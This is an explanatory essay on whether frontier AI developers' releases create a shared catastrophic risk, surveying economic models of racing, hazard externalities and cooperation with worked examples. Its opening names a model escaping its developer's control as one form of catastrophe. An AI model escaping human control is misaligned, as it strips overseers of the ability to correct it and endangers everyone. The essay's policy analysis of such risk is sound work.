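# Do frontier AI developers' releases create a catastrophic risk that everyone shares?

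## What the claim says

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer questions in most fields and carry out long tasks on a computer. People who work on AI policy call these companies frontier developers. A developer releases a model when it makes the model available outside the company. Some of the harm that follows is ordinary in size, such as a false medical answer or faulty code. Catastrophic tail risk is the small probability of a loss far larger than any ordinary harm on record, such as one caused by a pandemic that terrorists design with a model's help or by a model that escapes its developer's control.

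Some economists, lawyers and policy researchers argue that each release raises the probability of a catastrophe whose losses nobody can opt out of. Keeping that probability low would then be a public good, like clean air, and companies acting alone would supply too little of it. Kolt made an early legal version of this argument in a law review article on "algorithmic black swans", rare and extreme events that are hard to foresee and easy to explain afterwards. Kolt argued that the organisations that build AI systems have little reason to install adequate safeguards because they do not bear the cost of harms that spread across society.

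Most of the formal models date from 2025 and 2026. They use assumed payoffs and dangers to predict what self-interested companies would do. No AI catastrophe of the size in question has happened yet, so no model can start from a measured probability.

### Four claims in one

The argument bundles together four claims:

1. What frontier developers do raises the probability of an extreme event.
2. The losses from that event fall on everyone, including developers that did nothing to cause it.
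3. Each developer therefore holds back less than all would want.
4. Severe incidents depend on aggregate deployment, the total use of AI models across all developers.

Some of these four claims can be true while others are false, so each needs its own evidence. If a model failed so badly that it ruined only its developer and the customers who signed up for it, the developer would have raised the danger, but the loss would be private. If the danger were so large and so clearly shared that every developer slowed down to protect itself, the danger would be real and the losses shared, but no developer would be holding back too little. If the danger came entirely from the single most capable model, it would hardly matter how many people use AI.

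### Putting a number on the danger

A catastrophe happens once, if at all, so its frequency is not much help. The models use a hazard rate instead: the probability per unit of time that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the accumulated hazard, H. The probability of getting through the period safely, the survival probability, is exp(−H), and the probability of catastrophe is what remains:

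P = 1 − exp(−H)

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives the example of a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year, which makes the cumulative hazard H 0.12 and the probability of catastrophe P about 11 percent. P is below 12 percent because a catastrophe can occur in the last month only if none occurred in the first eleven. If the rate stays at 1 percent a month for ten years, H is 1.2 and P is about 70 percent.

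The developers' hazards add up, so the combined probability of catastrophe is less than the sum of their separate probabilities. If two developers each contribute a hazard of 1 percent a month, the accumulated hazard for the year is 0.24 and the probability of catastrophe is about 21 percent, a little less than twice the 11 percent for one developer.

Gan also uses the formula in reverse, to calculate the accumulated hazard from an assumed probability of catastrophe. The paper's main scenario assumes a 75 percent probability during the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. The accumulated hazard is then about 1.39. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan repeats the main calculations with 25 percent. Both figures are inputs, which Gan describes as a scenario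 rather than estimates.

In his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), the Australian minister Andrew Leigh treats the probability of extinction as rising with the stock of dangerous capability and falling with the stock of defensive capacity. A model that finds software vulnerabilities helps both attackers and defenders, so whether its release raises the danger depends on which effect is larger. Kolt takes the pessimistic side, arguing that more capable systems are not necessarily more trustworthy and that users give them higher-stakes work regardless.

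In Gan's model, slower development gives safety research more time to accumulate before each new level of capability arrives, but it also exposes people for longer to models that are already dangerous. If safety research produced no knowledge, slowing down in the model would only add exposure, so the case for restraint depends on an assumption about how fast safety knowledge grows.

### Who loses, and who pays to prevent it

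The claim relies mainly on three terms from economics. An externality is a cost or benefit that a decision puts on people who had no part in it, such as the car exhaust breathed by people who live along a road. Something is non-excludable when nobody can keep others from using it, as with fish in the open ocean. A public good is non-excludable, and one person can also enjoy it without leaving less for others. Ocean fish are not a public good because every catch leaves fewer, but clean air is. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, compares AI safety with clean air and other standard examples.

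A low probability of AI catastrophe fits the definition if the losses would reach everyone. A developer that pays to lower the probability lowers it for its competitors too. Blomquist and colleagues explain that the developer bears the cost but cannot capture the full benefit, so each developer has a reason to let others pay, which economists call free riding. In the Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh writes the problem as an inequality in which the marginal social benefit of reducing the risk exceeds the marginal private benefit. Mengesha (2026) argues that the same pattern of diffuse benefits and concentrated costs leads the industry to underinvest in its shared ability to withstand failures.

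The hazard externality is the part of the danger added by one developer's action that falls on others. Gan calculates that with three identical labs, each counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds, because the other two thirds of the damage falls on its rivals' stakes. The calculation leaves out the public's losses because Gan's labs care about their own future profits. "Less than all would want" can therefore mean less than the developers would choose together or less than society would choose. Society might want more restraint than the developers would, because the public also bears losses, or less, because customers gain from having better AI sooner.

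The formal models assume that developers share the losses. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any lab wipes out every lab's stake. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of mental work. According to a UChicago News article on its results, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the damage in such a race reaches everyone "whether your firm did it or not".

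A smaller disaster could also hurt developers that did not cause it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) compares such an event to Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant whose reactor partly melted down in 1979. A similar accident in AI could make the public lose trust in the whole industry and bring on a new "AI winter", a period when funding and interest dry up. The industry would share that commercial loss, but it would fall far short of a catastrophe for everyone.

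Safety is only partly a public good, because customers dislike models that cause them trouble. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes a provider that can charge firms more to build on its AI model when the model is safer, which gives it a private reason to invest in safety. That reason is strongest for everyday failures that harm customers and much weaker for rare, enormous losses to strangers, so the claim that the market undersupplies safety has to be about those losses.

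The claim that shared losses lead to too little restraint depends on the prize and on how rivals can respond to one another, even when the losses are completely shared. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players racing for a prize that goes almost entirely to the winner. A catastrophe harms both players equally whoever causes it, so its size does not affect the choice between deploying now and waiting, and neither slows down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms earn profits continuously, watch each other's progress and can change speed at any date. If the danger is high enough, there is no equilibrium in which both firms race forever.

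The claim's meaning also depends on the aggregation rule, which is how separate developers' actions combine into one total risk. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish three ways in which the parties can supply a public good. Under aggregate effort, all contributions add up. Under the weakest link, the least careful party sets the level of protection for everyone. Under the single best shot, one success, such as a breakthrough in proving that software behaves as intended, benefits everyone. Danger can combine in similar ways. Gan averages the hazards of all the labs, while in Fudenberg and Koh's model the more capable firm alone determines the danger for both. A flaw in a model that many systems share follows a different pattern. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) finds that, for AI agents in finance, adding more agents built on the same model does not dilute such a flaw.

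### Release, deployment, testing and capability

AI developers do several things that could be dangerous, although public argument tends to treat the release of a model as the moment when danger begins. Deployment is any use of a model on real work or live systems, inside or outside the company. A developer that lets an unreleased model write the company's code has deployed that model without releasing it. Testing means running a model to find out what it can do and how it behaves, usually in a setting meant to keep it away from live systems, and it becomes dangerous if that separation fails. Capability growth means making stronger models, which can go on for months without the public seeing anything.

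Gan's model separates two of these dangers. State hazard comes from having an AI model of a given capability in use, and it builds up month by month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger AI model whose properties nobody yet knows. A pause in capability research stops only the step hazard. In the main scenario, Gan assumes that each hazard accounts for half of the total.

Fudenberg and Koh assume a safety threshold that rises steadily as research and institutions improve. The hazard depends on how far the more capable firm exceeds that threshold. In one variant, firms deploy models a fixed time after developing them internally, and only deployed models create profit or risk. Even then, the hazard depends on how capable the deployed models are, not on how many people use them.

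The same is true of most of the formal work on frontier developers:

| Model | What raises the danger | Who loses in a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Gan | Higher capability, faster growth in capability, less safety knowledge | Every lab |
| Fudenberg and Koh | The leading firm's distance above the safety threshold | Both firms |
| Tan | Early and fast deployment of AGI | Both players |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | More resources for speed and fewer for safety | Every firm |

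None of these links the hazard to the number of releases or the amount of use. So a finding that developers race too fast is not evidence that one more release, or another million users, makes a catastrophe more likely.

Support for the claim about aggregate deployment has to come from other work. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) is an exception among the models because its systemic risk depends on total AI adoption, and each individual ignores their own contribution to it. But the decision-makers in that model are users of AI, not the companies that build it. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues, without a formal model, that the faster AI systems spread, the more places there are where a failure can start and travel. A fault in a system that runs a wastewater plant could discharge untreated waste. If AI also controlled the cooling water for the data centres it runs on,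 a single failure could have far wider consequences.

The link between total use and catastrophic risk is more plausible for some kinds of catastrophe than for others. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) separates disasters that centre on a few systems or people going rogue from large correlated losses that cascade through many interacting agents. More agents in more places would plausibly make a cascade worse, but one sufficiently capable model may be enough for a disaster caused by a rogue system or a lone terrorist.

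### Three views

One view is that developers add to a shared risk and hold back too little. Each developer gains from being first but bears only part of the risk its speed creates, so competition pushes them all to move faster than they would if they agreed on a pace.

Another argument is that the shared danger makes developers hold back. A company that would lose its whole future in a catastrophe has its own reasons to avoid one, and if the danger is high enough, rivals may slow down without a government telling them to.

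Others think that releases add little shared danger, or reduce it. They argue that a release's marginal risk, the risk it adds to what already exists, is often small, and that wider access also helps the people who find faults and build defences.

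## The view that developers add to a shared danger and hold back too little

In an invented example, five identical developers each choose an amount of deployment, a. A developer that deploys a earns 20a − 10a², so its first units bring in more than its later ones. Each unit deployed by any developer adds one percentage point to the probability of a catastrophe. The catastrophe would cost each developer 100 and people outside the industry 1,000 in total.

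If deployment carried no danger, each developer would stop where another unit earned nothing, at a = 1. The danger gives it a reason to stop a little earlier, because one more unit raises the chance of losing 100 by one percentage point, an expected loss of 1. The developer therefore stops where the extra earnings, 20 − 20a, equal 1, so a = 0.95. All five do the same, so total deployment is 4.75 units and the probability of catastrophe is 4.75 percent.

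Suppose the five developers choose a together. One more unit now adds 5 to their expected loss, because all five stand to lose. They stop at a = 0.75, and the probability falls to 3.75 percent. If they also counted the losses of outsiders, one more unit would add 15, and they would stop at a = 0.25, with a probability of 1.25 percent.

| Whose losses count | Expected cost of one more unit | Deployment by each developer | Probability of catastrophe | Each developer's expected net gain | Outsiders' expected loss |
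|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own | 1 | 0.95 | 4.75% | 5.2 | 47.5 |
| All five developers' | 5 | 0.75 | 3.75% | 5.6 | 37.5 |
| Everyone's | 15 | 0.25 | 1.25% | 3.1 | 12.5 |

There are two externalities here. Developers put a danger on each other, and they put a much larger one on everybody else. A pact among the developers removes only the first. It lowers the probability by one percentage point, when counting everyone's losses would lower it by three and a half. The developers would have no reason of their own to go further, since each one's net gain would drop from 5.6 to 3.1. (The example leaves out customers. If they gained from having more AI, the best level of deployment would be higher than 0.25.)

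The pact is also hard to keep. If one developer goes back to 0.95 while the other four stay at 0.75, its net gain rises from 5.6 to 6.0. Without a pact, a developer that cuts its deployment to 0.75 while its rivals stay at 0.95 loses 0.4. Its four rivals gain 0.2 each, and outsiders gain 2.

This argument applies even if developers are careful and believe in the danger. Each of the five fears the catastrophe and cuts back from 1 to 0.95 because of it. The objection is only that they hold back less than they would if they bore or shared the whole loss.

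### A shared resource that can fail

The example belongs to a family of models in which people can ruin a shared resource by overusing it. In *Controlling Human Utilization of Failure-Prone Systems via Taxes* (Hota and Sundaram, 2018), each player divides a budget between a safe investment with a fixed return and a shared resource. The probability that the resource fails rises with total use, at an increasing rate. If it fails, the players lose everything they put into it. Fisheries and some transport and communication networks fit this description.

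As in the five-developer example, each player's use makes failure more likely for all the others. But in Hota and Sundaram's game, a player can leave the shared resource. Once the others' total use passes a certain level, the player's best choice is to keep everything in the safe resource. Similarly, a fisherman who expects the stock to collapse can sell his boat. This limits overuse somewhat, since those who remain share the resource with fewer users.

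Under the claim about AI catastrophe, that restraint disappears, because a developer that closes down still suffers the catastrophe if a rival causes it. In the five-developer example, each developer's best choice is therefore 0.95 whatever the others do. A developer that quit would lose its earnings and avoid only the small part of the danger that it was adding itself.

### Adding a race

The argument so far has assumed that a developer's earnings don't depend on what its rivals do. Most people who think developers hold back too little believe that earnings depend heavily on rivals' actions, and that this makes matters worse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a company that cuts its safety testing to deploy sooner, which improves its market position. The others then cut theirs to keep up. They all end up investing less in safety than they would prefer, while their relative positions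 are about the same as before.

The formal version of this view goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016). In its model, several teams compete to build the first advanced AI, and taking precautions lowers both a team's chance of being first and the chance of a disaster. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, notes that only one team succeeds in this model, so the danger depends entirely on how careful that team was. *Racing to the Precipice* mainly examines how the teams' knowledge of their own and each other's strength changes the precautions they take.

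As evidence that companies behave this way, Tan points to OpenAI, which in May 2024 disbanded a team working on the safety of future, more capable systems after both of its leaders had left. Tan also cites other safety researchers who resigned that year, saying that commercial deadlines were taking precedence. These events fit the view but are weak evidence for it, because a company can close a team for many reasons. To show that competition was the cause, one would need to know how much the company would have spent on safety if a common rule had also bound its rivals, and nobody has observed that.

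The models take another approach to the question by describing what a company that cares only about its own future would do, first in a race and then under a common rule.

### What a month of delay is worth

Gan combines the shared danger and the race in one model with three labs. The model covers what he calls the takeoff period, which runs from automated machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists.

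Each lab divides its computing power (compute) among serving customers, making models more capable and doing safety research. At full speed, 50 percent goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. Compute doubles every six months whatever the lab decides, and better models speed up the research that produces their successors. The full-speed takeoff period lasts 18 months. The labs take about 15 months to get halfway and about three to cover the second half, where Gan assumes three quarters of the danger falls.

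Because compute keeps growing, a lab has to cut its research a great deal to slow takeoff substantially. Halving the research share from 50 to 25 percent lengthens takeoff only from 18 months to about 22.

The danger at any moment depends on the state hazard of the models in use, the step hazard of training stronger ones, and the stock of safety knowledge, S:

hazard rate = (state hazard + step hazard) × exp(−S)

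Because of the last factor, knowledge reduces both hazards by the same proportion. At the usual level of effort, a year of safety research adds about 1.03 to S and multiplies the hazard at every later level of capability by 0.36, so one extra year of preparation would remove almost two thirds of the danger still to come.

Gan derives this large effect from an assumption, not from any measurement of safety research. The AI Futures Project, whose worked example also supplies the 75 percent, judged that independent risk assessments with a government cap would lower the probability of catastrophe to about 40 percent. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period would lower it by the same amount, and calculates from that how fast safety knowledge must grow.

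From these he calculates what he calls the value of a month, the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the accumulated hazard, H. At full speed, the safety knowledge gained in the extra month lowers H by about 0.108, while the longer exposure to dangerous models raises it by about 0.026. The net reduction, after rounding, is 0.083, or 8.3 percent a month. One more month would lower a 75 percent probability of catastrophe to about 73 percent.

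### Why a racing lab refuses the month

A lab accepts another month of delay when the benefits of waiting are at least as great as the drawbacks. Gan calls the point where the two are equal the lab's hurdle.

Under a common rule, all three labs slow down together. None loses ground to a rival, so the only cost of waiting is that profits come later, which Gan discounts at 3 percent a year, or 0.25 percent a month. The labs keep slowing down until another month of delay would lower the accumulated hazard by no more than that.

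A lab that decides alone needs a greater benefit before it will delay, for two reasons. The first is the hazard externality. The lab bears all the losses from its own delay but counts only a third of the hazard it removes, so a month's delay has to remove three times as much hazard, 0.75 percent, before the lab will accept it.

The second reason is that the labs compete for a commercial prize that makes up half of the industry's final value. A lab that finishes a year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, against 33 percent if all three finish together. Giving up a month lowers that chance, which adds another 7.5 percentage points to the hurdle in the model. The total is 8.3 percent a month, exactly what a month is worth at full speed, so the labs don't slow down.

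Gan then removes the two forces, first one at a time and then both:

| What the labs face | Hurdle, percent a month | Share of compute in capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality | 8.3 | 50% | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75 | 3.1% | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.75 | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25 | 0.06% | 5.8% |

Racing labs get through the takeoff period in 18 months. Under a common rule they take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to about 6 percent. If the rule also required every lab to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the probability would fall to 4.1 percent.

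The gap between 18 and 69 months is so wide partly because labs in this model lose little by delaying. They care about what they own at the end of the takeoff period and count no revenue from customers along the way. A research share of 0.06 percent is close to a halt, and a real company would have to explain it to investors for more than five years. If the rule could delay the end of the period by at most a year, the lowest probability of catastrophe it could achieve would be 47 percent.

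The common rule in this model corresponds to the pact in the five-developer example. The rule serves the labs' joint interest, so 69 months is not an estimate of the best pace for society.

### How much of the speed comes from the contest

Gan's main finding is that the contest causes most of the risk. Removing it first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the reduction achieved by the common rule.

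However, the contest's share of the reduction depends heavily on the order of removal. If the hazard externality is removed first, the probability falls from 75 to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39 percent of the total reduction. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard behaves as though every private reward for speed, including the better odds of winning the prize, were three times as large. Averaged over both orders, the contest's share is 65 percent.

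Even that number depends partly on how Gan set up the calculation. His model includes a contest sensitivity, which is how strongly a head start improves a lab's odds. Gan has no data on it, so he assumes that racing labs put half their compute into capability research and picks the sensitivity that makes this their best choice. In the model, a month is worth 8.3 percent and the labs still refuse it. Discounting and the hazard externality together explain only 0.75 percentage points of that, and Gan attributes the remaining 7.5 to the contest because the model includes no other explanation. He acknowledges that the assumed racing speed largely determines the contest's share of the hurdle.

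The calculation shows only that if a lab believed full speed carried a 75 percent chance of destroying everything it owned, and cared only about its own future profits, then impatience and indifference to its rivals' losses would not be enough to keep it at full speed. It would need another strong reason, which might be a commercial prize. A lab might also stay at full speed because the people who run it do not believe the risk is 75 percent.

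The model gives a rough measure of how much this second possibility matters. With a 25 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed, the contest's average share falls to 44 percent and the hazard externality becomes the larger part. Below about 12 percent, no contest sensitivity produces the assumed racing speed. At 10 percent, a month of delay is worth only 0.63 percent, less than the 0.75 percent that a lab requires even with no prize to win, so discounting and the hazard externality would already push labs past that speed. According to Gan, surveys of AI researchers have median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff, so they should be lower than Gan's figure. Still, a lab whose managers thought the danger was about that large would go as fast as Gan's racing labs even without a contest.

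This makes the race less important, but the broader claim still holds. At 25 percent, a common rule still lowers the probability of catastrophe to 3.8 percent. The labs hold back too little in both cases, but for different reasons.

The forecast also depends on how much a few months' lead is worth in the AI market, which the model takes as given. When Gan makes a head start half as decisive and keeps everything else fixed, the racing labs cut their research share to 8 percent and take 29 months, and the probability of catastrophe drops to 49 percent. When he makes a head start twice as decisive, the labs put all the compute they can into research.

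### More firms, less safety

In Gan's model of the race, every lab keeps its safety research at 5 percent of its compute. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead let each firm choose how to divide its limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of what they call doom but delays arrival.

They then ask what happens when the same total resources are spread over more firms. Each firm puts a larger fraction into speed, so the industry as a whole moves faster and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. This happens because safety protects every firm, including those that didn't invest in it, while speed improves only the odds of the firm that invests in it.

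The second result is that reaching AGI has a positive expected value for the firm that gets there only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms give up so much safety for speed that the expected value is negative, but they race anyway. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work, Wioletta Dziuda gives the reason: a firm suffers the catastrophe whether or not it takes part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This is the missing exit described in the fishery comparison, because a firm that could protect itself by leaving would leave a race with a negative expected value.

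UChicago Harris suggests that the model explains why some heads of AI companies warn of disaster and ask for regulation while spending billions on development. A common rule would relieve the pressure on all of them, so they could sincerely want one and still refuse to slow down alone. This is a fair explanation of behaviour that otherwise looks hypocritical. But an executive who thought the danger real but small, or who expected regulation to hurt smaller rivals more, could just as easily act this way, so we can't tell from the behaviour which explanation is right.

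The result about the number of firms assumes that the industry's resources are fixed, so a new firm takes its share from the others. It may not apply when a new firm brings in new money, and whether more firms mean more total danger depends on how their separate dangers combine. The result also assumes that a firm must give up speed to gain safety, which is most plausible for the rare, enormous losses that customers do not pay extra to avoid.

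### When the catastrophe drops out of the decision

Tan's finding that the size of a shared catastrophe does not slow the race needs only two lines of algebra.

Two players can each deploy AGI. V is the value of the prize, I is the cost of deploying, and D is what a catastrophe costs each player. The probability that the AGI turns out to be safe is π. If the winner takes everything, the two payoffs at the moment of deployment are:

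- deploy first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- let the other player deploy: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from the catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. The player deploys whenever the remainder, πV − I, is positive.

An invented example illustrates how strange the result is. The prize is 30, the cost of deploying is 10, the probability of safety is 80 percent, and the loss from a catastrophe is 100. Deploying first is worth 24 − 20 − 10 = −6, while letting the rival deploy first is worth −20. So the player deploys, expecting to lose, although both players would be better off if nobody deployed. If the loss from a catastrophe is 1,000 instead, deploying is worth −186 and waiting is worth −200, so the advantage of going first is still 14.

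Tan calls the range in which this happens the suicide region. With the first set of numbers, a player wants to go first once the prize reaches 12.5, but deployment is worth nothing to that player until the prize reaches 37.5. For the two players together, the threshold is 62.5, because the catastrophe harms both. When the loss is 1,000, a player still wants to go first at 12.5, but the 37.5 threshold rises to 262.5. A bigger catastrophe therefore widens the range of cases in which players act in ways they expect to regret, without making anyone more cautious.

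Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where the horror of war gives a country a reason not to strike first, because holding back avoids the war. If a rival is about to deploy AGI anyway, a player can't avoid the danger by holding back.

The result depends on that last condition. The catastrophe cancels out of the comparison because waiting doesn't change its probability. In Tan's equations, AGI becomes safer the longer the players spend on safety research, but in the comparison above somebody deploys now in either case, so neither player can make AGI safer by waiting.

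Suppose instead that the rival is not quite ready. If the player waits, deployment comes after more safety research, and the probability of safety is 90 percent rather than 80. When the loss is 100, waiting is worth −10 and deploying −6, so the player still deploys. When the loss is 1,000, waiting is worth −100 and deploying −186, so the player waits. The size of the catastrophe therefore matters again whenever one player's waiting makes the outcome even slightly safer. So the cancellation applies much better to the last moments of a very close race than to a race in which the leader is a year ahead. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which watch each other and can slow down at any time, behave quite differently for related reasons.

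The cancellation depends less on the assumption that the winner takes everything, and still holds if the second player gets some share of the prize. But that assumption does affect how early the players move. If the second player can expect 30 percent of the prize, the first threshold rises from 12.5 to about 31. Tan is mainly considering the United States and China, and expects the loser to be left with almost nothing. This is harder to believe for companies selling to the same customers. In Gan's contest, two labs that trail by a year still have a combined 45 percent chance of winning the prize.

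Tan also considers a player that thinks it is more careful than its rival. The possible loss from a catastrophe then no longer cancels out, and it strengthens the incentive to go first. If the player puts its own chance of success at 80 percent and its rival's at 70, the advantage of going first grows from 14 to 24 with a loss of 100, and to 114 with a loss of 1,000. The players who worry most about disaster and trust their rivals least therefore have the strongest reason to hurry. Tan finds this kind of reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Any one of them may be right about his own company, but they cannot all be right, and under the model they all have a reason to speed up.

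### Only the least careful developer counts

In the five-developer example and in Gan's model, the developers' dangers combine by addition or averaging, so everyone's restraint does some good. Polborn makes the less favourable assumption that the danger depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions. Each player decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but beyond some unknown point it destroys everybody.

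When the most reckless player sets the danger for everyone, any stricter player can relax its restrictions slightly and improve its chance of winning without adding to the danger. It therefore keeps relaxing them until it is just as reckless. This happens even though each player knows that its own choice could be the decisive one, which ought to make cooperation easier. In equilibrium, everyone is equally reckless, even if they disagree about how much winning is worth, and the player that values winning most determines how reckless they can all agree to be.

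Several levels of recklessness can be stable, and players who can coordinate would naturally settle on the safest. But if a small technical advantage is nearly certain to decide who wins, only complete recklessness is stable, even when the players value winning far less than avoiding a catastrophe. Polborn's result therefore depends on how much a small lead is worth, the same factor Gan has to make an assumption about to keep his labs at full speed.

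The view thus holds even if the danger adds up differently, but it is less secure if developers can learn from their rivals' releases. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that competition can distort the timing of deployment in either direction. When moving first brings an advantage, firms deploy too early, and more so when their technologies are similar. But a firm can also let its rival go first and learn from what goes wrong before entering. If enough firms prefer to wait, too few enter. A developer may therefore be cautious without being concerned for the public, or even afraid of a catastrophe that would ruin the developer itself.

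## The view that a shared danger makes developers hold back

A developer that cared nothing for the public might still slow down for fear of losing its own profits in a shared catastrophe. Fudenberg and Koh take this idea from Thomas Schelling, a theorist of nuclear strategy, who argued that rivals can restrain each other when they want to avoid the same disaster. Fudenberg and Koh work out how great the danger must be before profit-seeking AI firms restrain each other.

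### A race against a rising threshold

In the model, two firms watch each other's progress and choose at every moment how fast to develop, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). A firm developing at full speed raises its own profit at the rate α and lowers its rival's at the rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

The safety threshold represents progress in research and institutions, and rises at a constant speed g between zero and one. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster can end both firms' profits at any moment, and the hazard rate never falls as the gap grows. A pause does not remove the danger at once, because existing models remain above the threshold until it rises to their level.

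Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both firms always develop at full speed. In the pacing profile, a firm that is behind develops at full speed to catch up. The leader chooses how far above the threshold to go and then pauses until its rival or the threshold catches up, though in some situations it never pauses. When the firms are level with each other and with the threshold, both develop at speed g and neither creates danger.

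### How much danger it takes

Suppose, with invented numbers, that safety advances at half the firms' top speed, so g = 0.5. Developing at full speed raises a firm's own profit by 30 percent a year (α = 0.30) and lowers its rival's by 20 percent (β = 0.20), so α − β = 0.10. Firms discount future profits at a rate r of 15 percent a year. If both race, profits grow by 10 percent a year until a disaster ends them. If both pace, profits grow by 5 percent a year with no danger.

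Pacing therefore costs each firm 5 percentage points of growth a year, and it pays when racing would carry a hazard of more than 5 percent a year. The general formulas, for firms that start level with each other and with the threshold, give the value of each course as a multiple of current annual profit:

- pacing together: 1 / (r − g(α − β))
- racing together: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

Here λ is the hazard rate. In a real race it would probably rise as the firms moved further above the threshold, so Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an effective hazard, the constant rate that would make racing worth exactly as much. If R is the value of racing together from the threshold, then

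effective hazard = 1/R − (r − α + β)

Pacing together is worth more than racing together once the effective hazard exceeds (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.05 in the example. Fudenberg and Koh find a second cutoff at (1 − g)α, which is 0.15 in the example.

| Effective hazard per year | Value of racing together | Value of pacing together | Which profile is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14.3 | 10 | Racing |
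| 10% | 6.7 | 10 | Racing and pacing |
| 20% | 4 | 10 | Pacing |

At 2 percent, pacing cannot last, because either firm can start racing and earn at least the racing value whatever its rival does.

At 10 percent, both firms would be better off pacing, but they may race anyway, because a firm that expects its rival to race forever gains too little from slowing down. In a numerical example from Fudenberg and Koh, a firm with a small lead slows down against such a rival until the rival catches up, and then races again. The firm earns 0.3396 times its initial rate of profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. But pacing is also stable if each firm expects the other to pace. One way to keep it stable is a threat that both firms will race forever if either departs from the agreed pace.

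When the hazard is 20 percent, a firm with a lead would rather slow down even if its rival never does. It gives up 15 percentage points of growth but avoids the hazard for as long as it stays ahead. This also gives the firm behind some protection. If two firms are level and one pauses, the other becomes the leader and then has a reason to stop, because it fears its own ruin.

Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs. If g were 0.9 instead of 0.5, they would fall to 1 and 3 percent a year, because the firms would give up much less growth by keeping to the threshold.

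### How safe the restraint is

The pacing profile removes the danger only because the model includes a perfectly safe speed that both firms can recognise. Safety also advances at the same rate whatever the firms do, so neither has to contribute to it. The model therefore leaves out free riding on safety research, which is central to the argument that developers show too little restraint. In Gan's model, labs have to put compute into safety, and they face some danger even when they move very slowly.

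If safety is too far behind, the firms won't wait for it to catch up. In the example with a 10 percent hazard, two evenly matched firms above the threshold will pause for at most about 3.2 years. If the wait would be longer, both would rather race, because a disaster could well happen before the pause paid off. So the model predicts that firms above the threshold will hold back only if they are close to it.

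Firms can also cooperate in ways that benefit them and endanger others. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, in part of the middle range, there is an equilibrium in which the firms take turns at risky development and both earn more than they would by pacing. This requires the sum of the discount rate and the hazard to be less than α. The invented example meets that condition at a 10 percent hazard, since 0.15 + 0.10 is less than 0.30.

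### Capabilities that rivals cannot see

A threat to race in reply works only if each firm finds out when the other has sped up. AI companies often have stronger models internally than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay, L, between developing a model and deploying it, and rivals see the model only when it is deployed.

A firm that secretly races during the delay builds up a lead of (1 − g)L. When its rival notices and starts racing too, both develop at the same speed, so the lead never closes. The longer the delay, the more a firm gains by cheating. Pacing fails at any delay if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, and can survive any delay if the hazard is above the upper cutoff. Between the cutoffs, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough.

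With the invented numbers, that limit is about one year if the hazard is a constant 6 percent a year, and almost six years if it is 10 percent. A few months of secrecy would therefore matter mainly when the danger is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that a firm can benefit from letting others see its internal progress. They suggest using evaluators who work inside the company, such as staff of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In their model, this helps because cheating goes unnoticed for less time, even if the evaluators have no power to stop anything.

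### Why Tan's players race anyway

In Tan's model, a larger shared catastrophe does not slow the race. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model share the loss just as completely, but they stop when the danger is great enough. The main difference is that Tan assumes one player's restraint does not change the probability of disaster.

If one of Fudenberg and Koh's firms were in the position of Tan's players, level with a rival that is certain to race, the rival alone would determine how far the most capable model is above the threshold. The hazard would be the same whether or not the firm raced. Slowing down would reduce its profit without making anyone safer, so the size of the danger would not affect its decision, as in Tan's model.

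In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm with a lead lowers the hazard directly by slowing down, because its own capability determines the hazard. A firm without a lead can lower it only if its rival responds by slowing down too. Tan's players act at the last moment before deployment, when they can't lower the hazard in either way. He contrasts his result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose whether to cooperate before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first.

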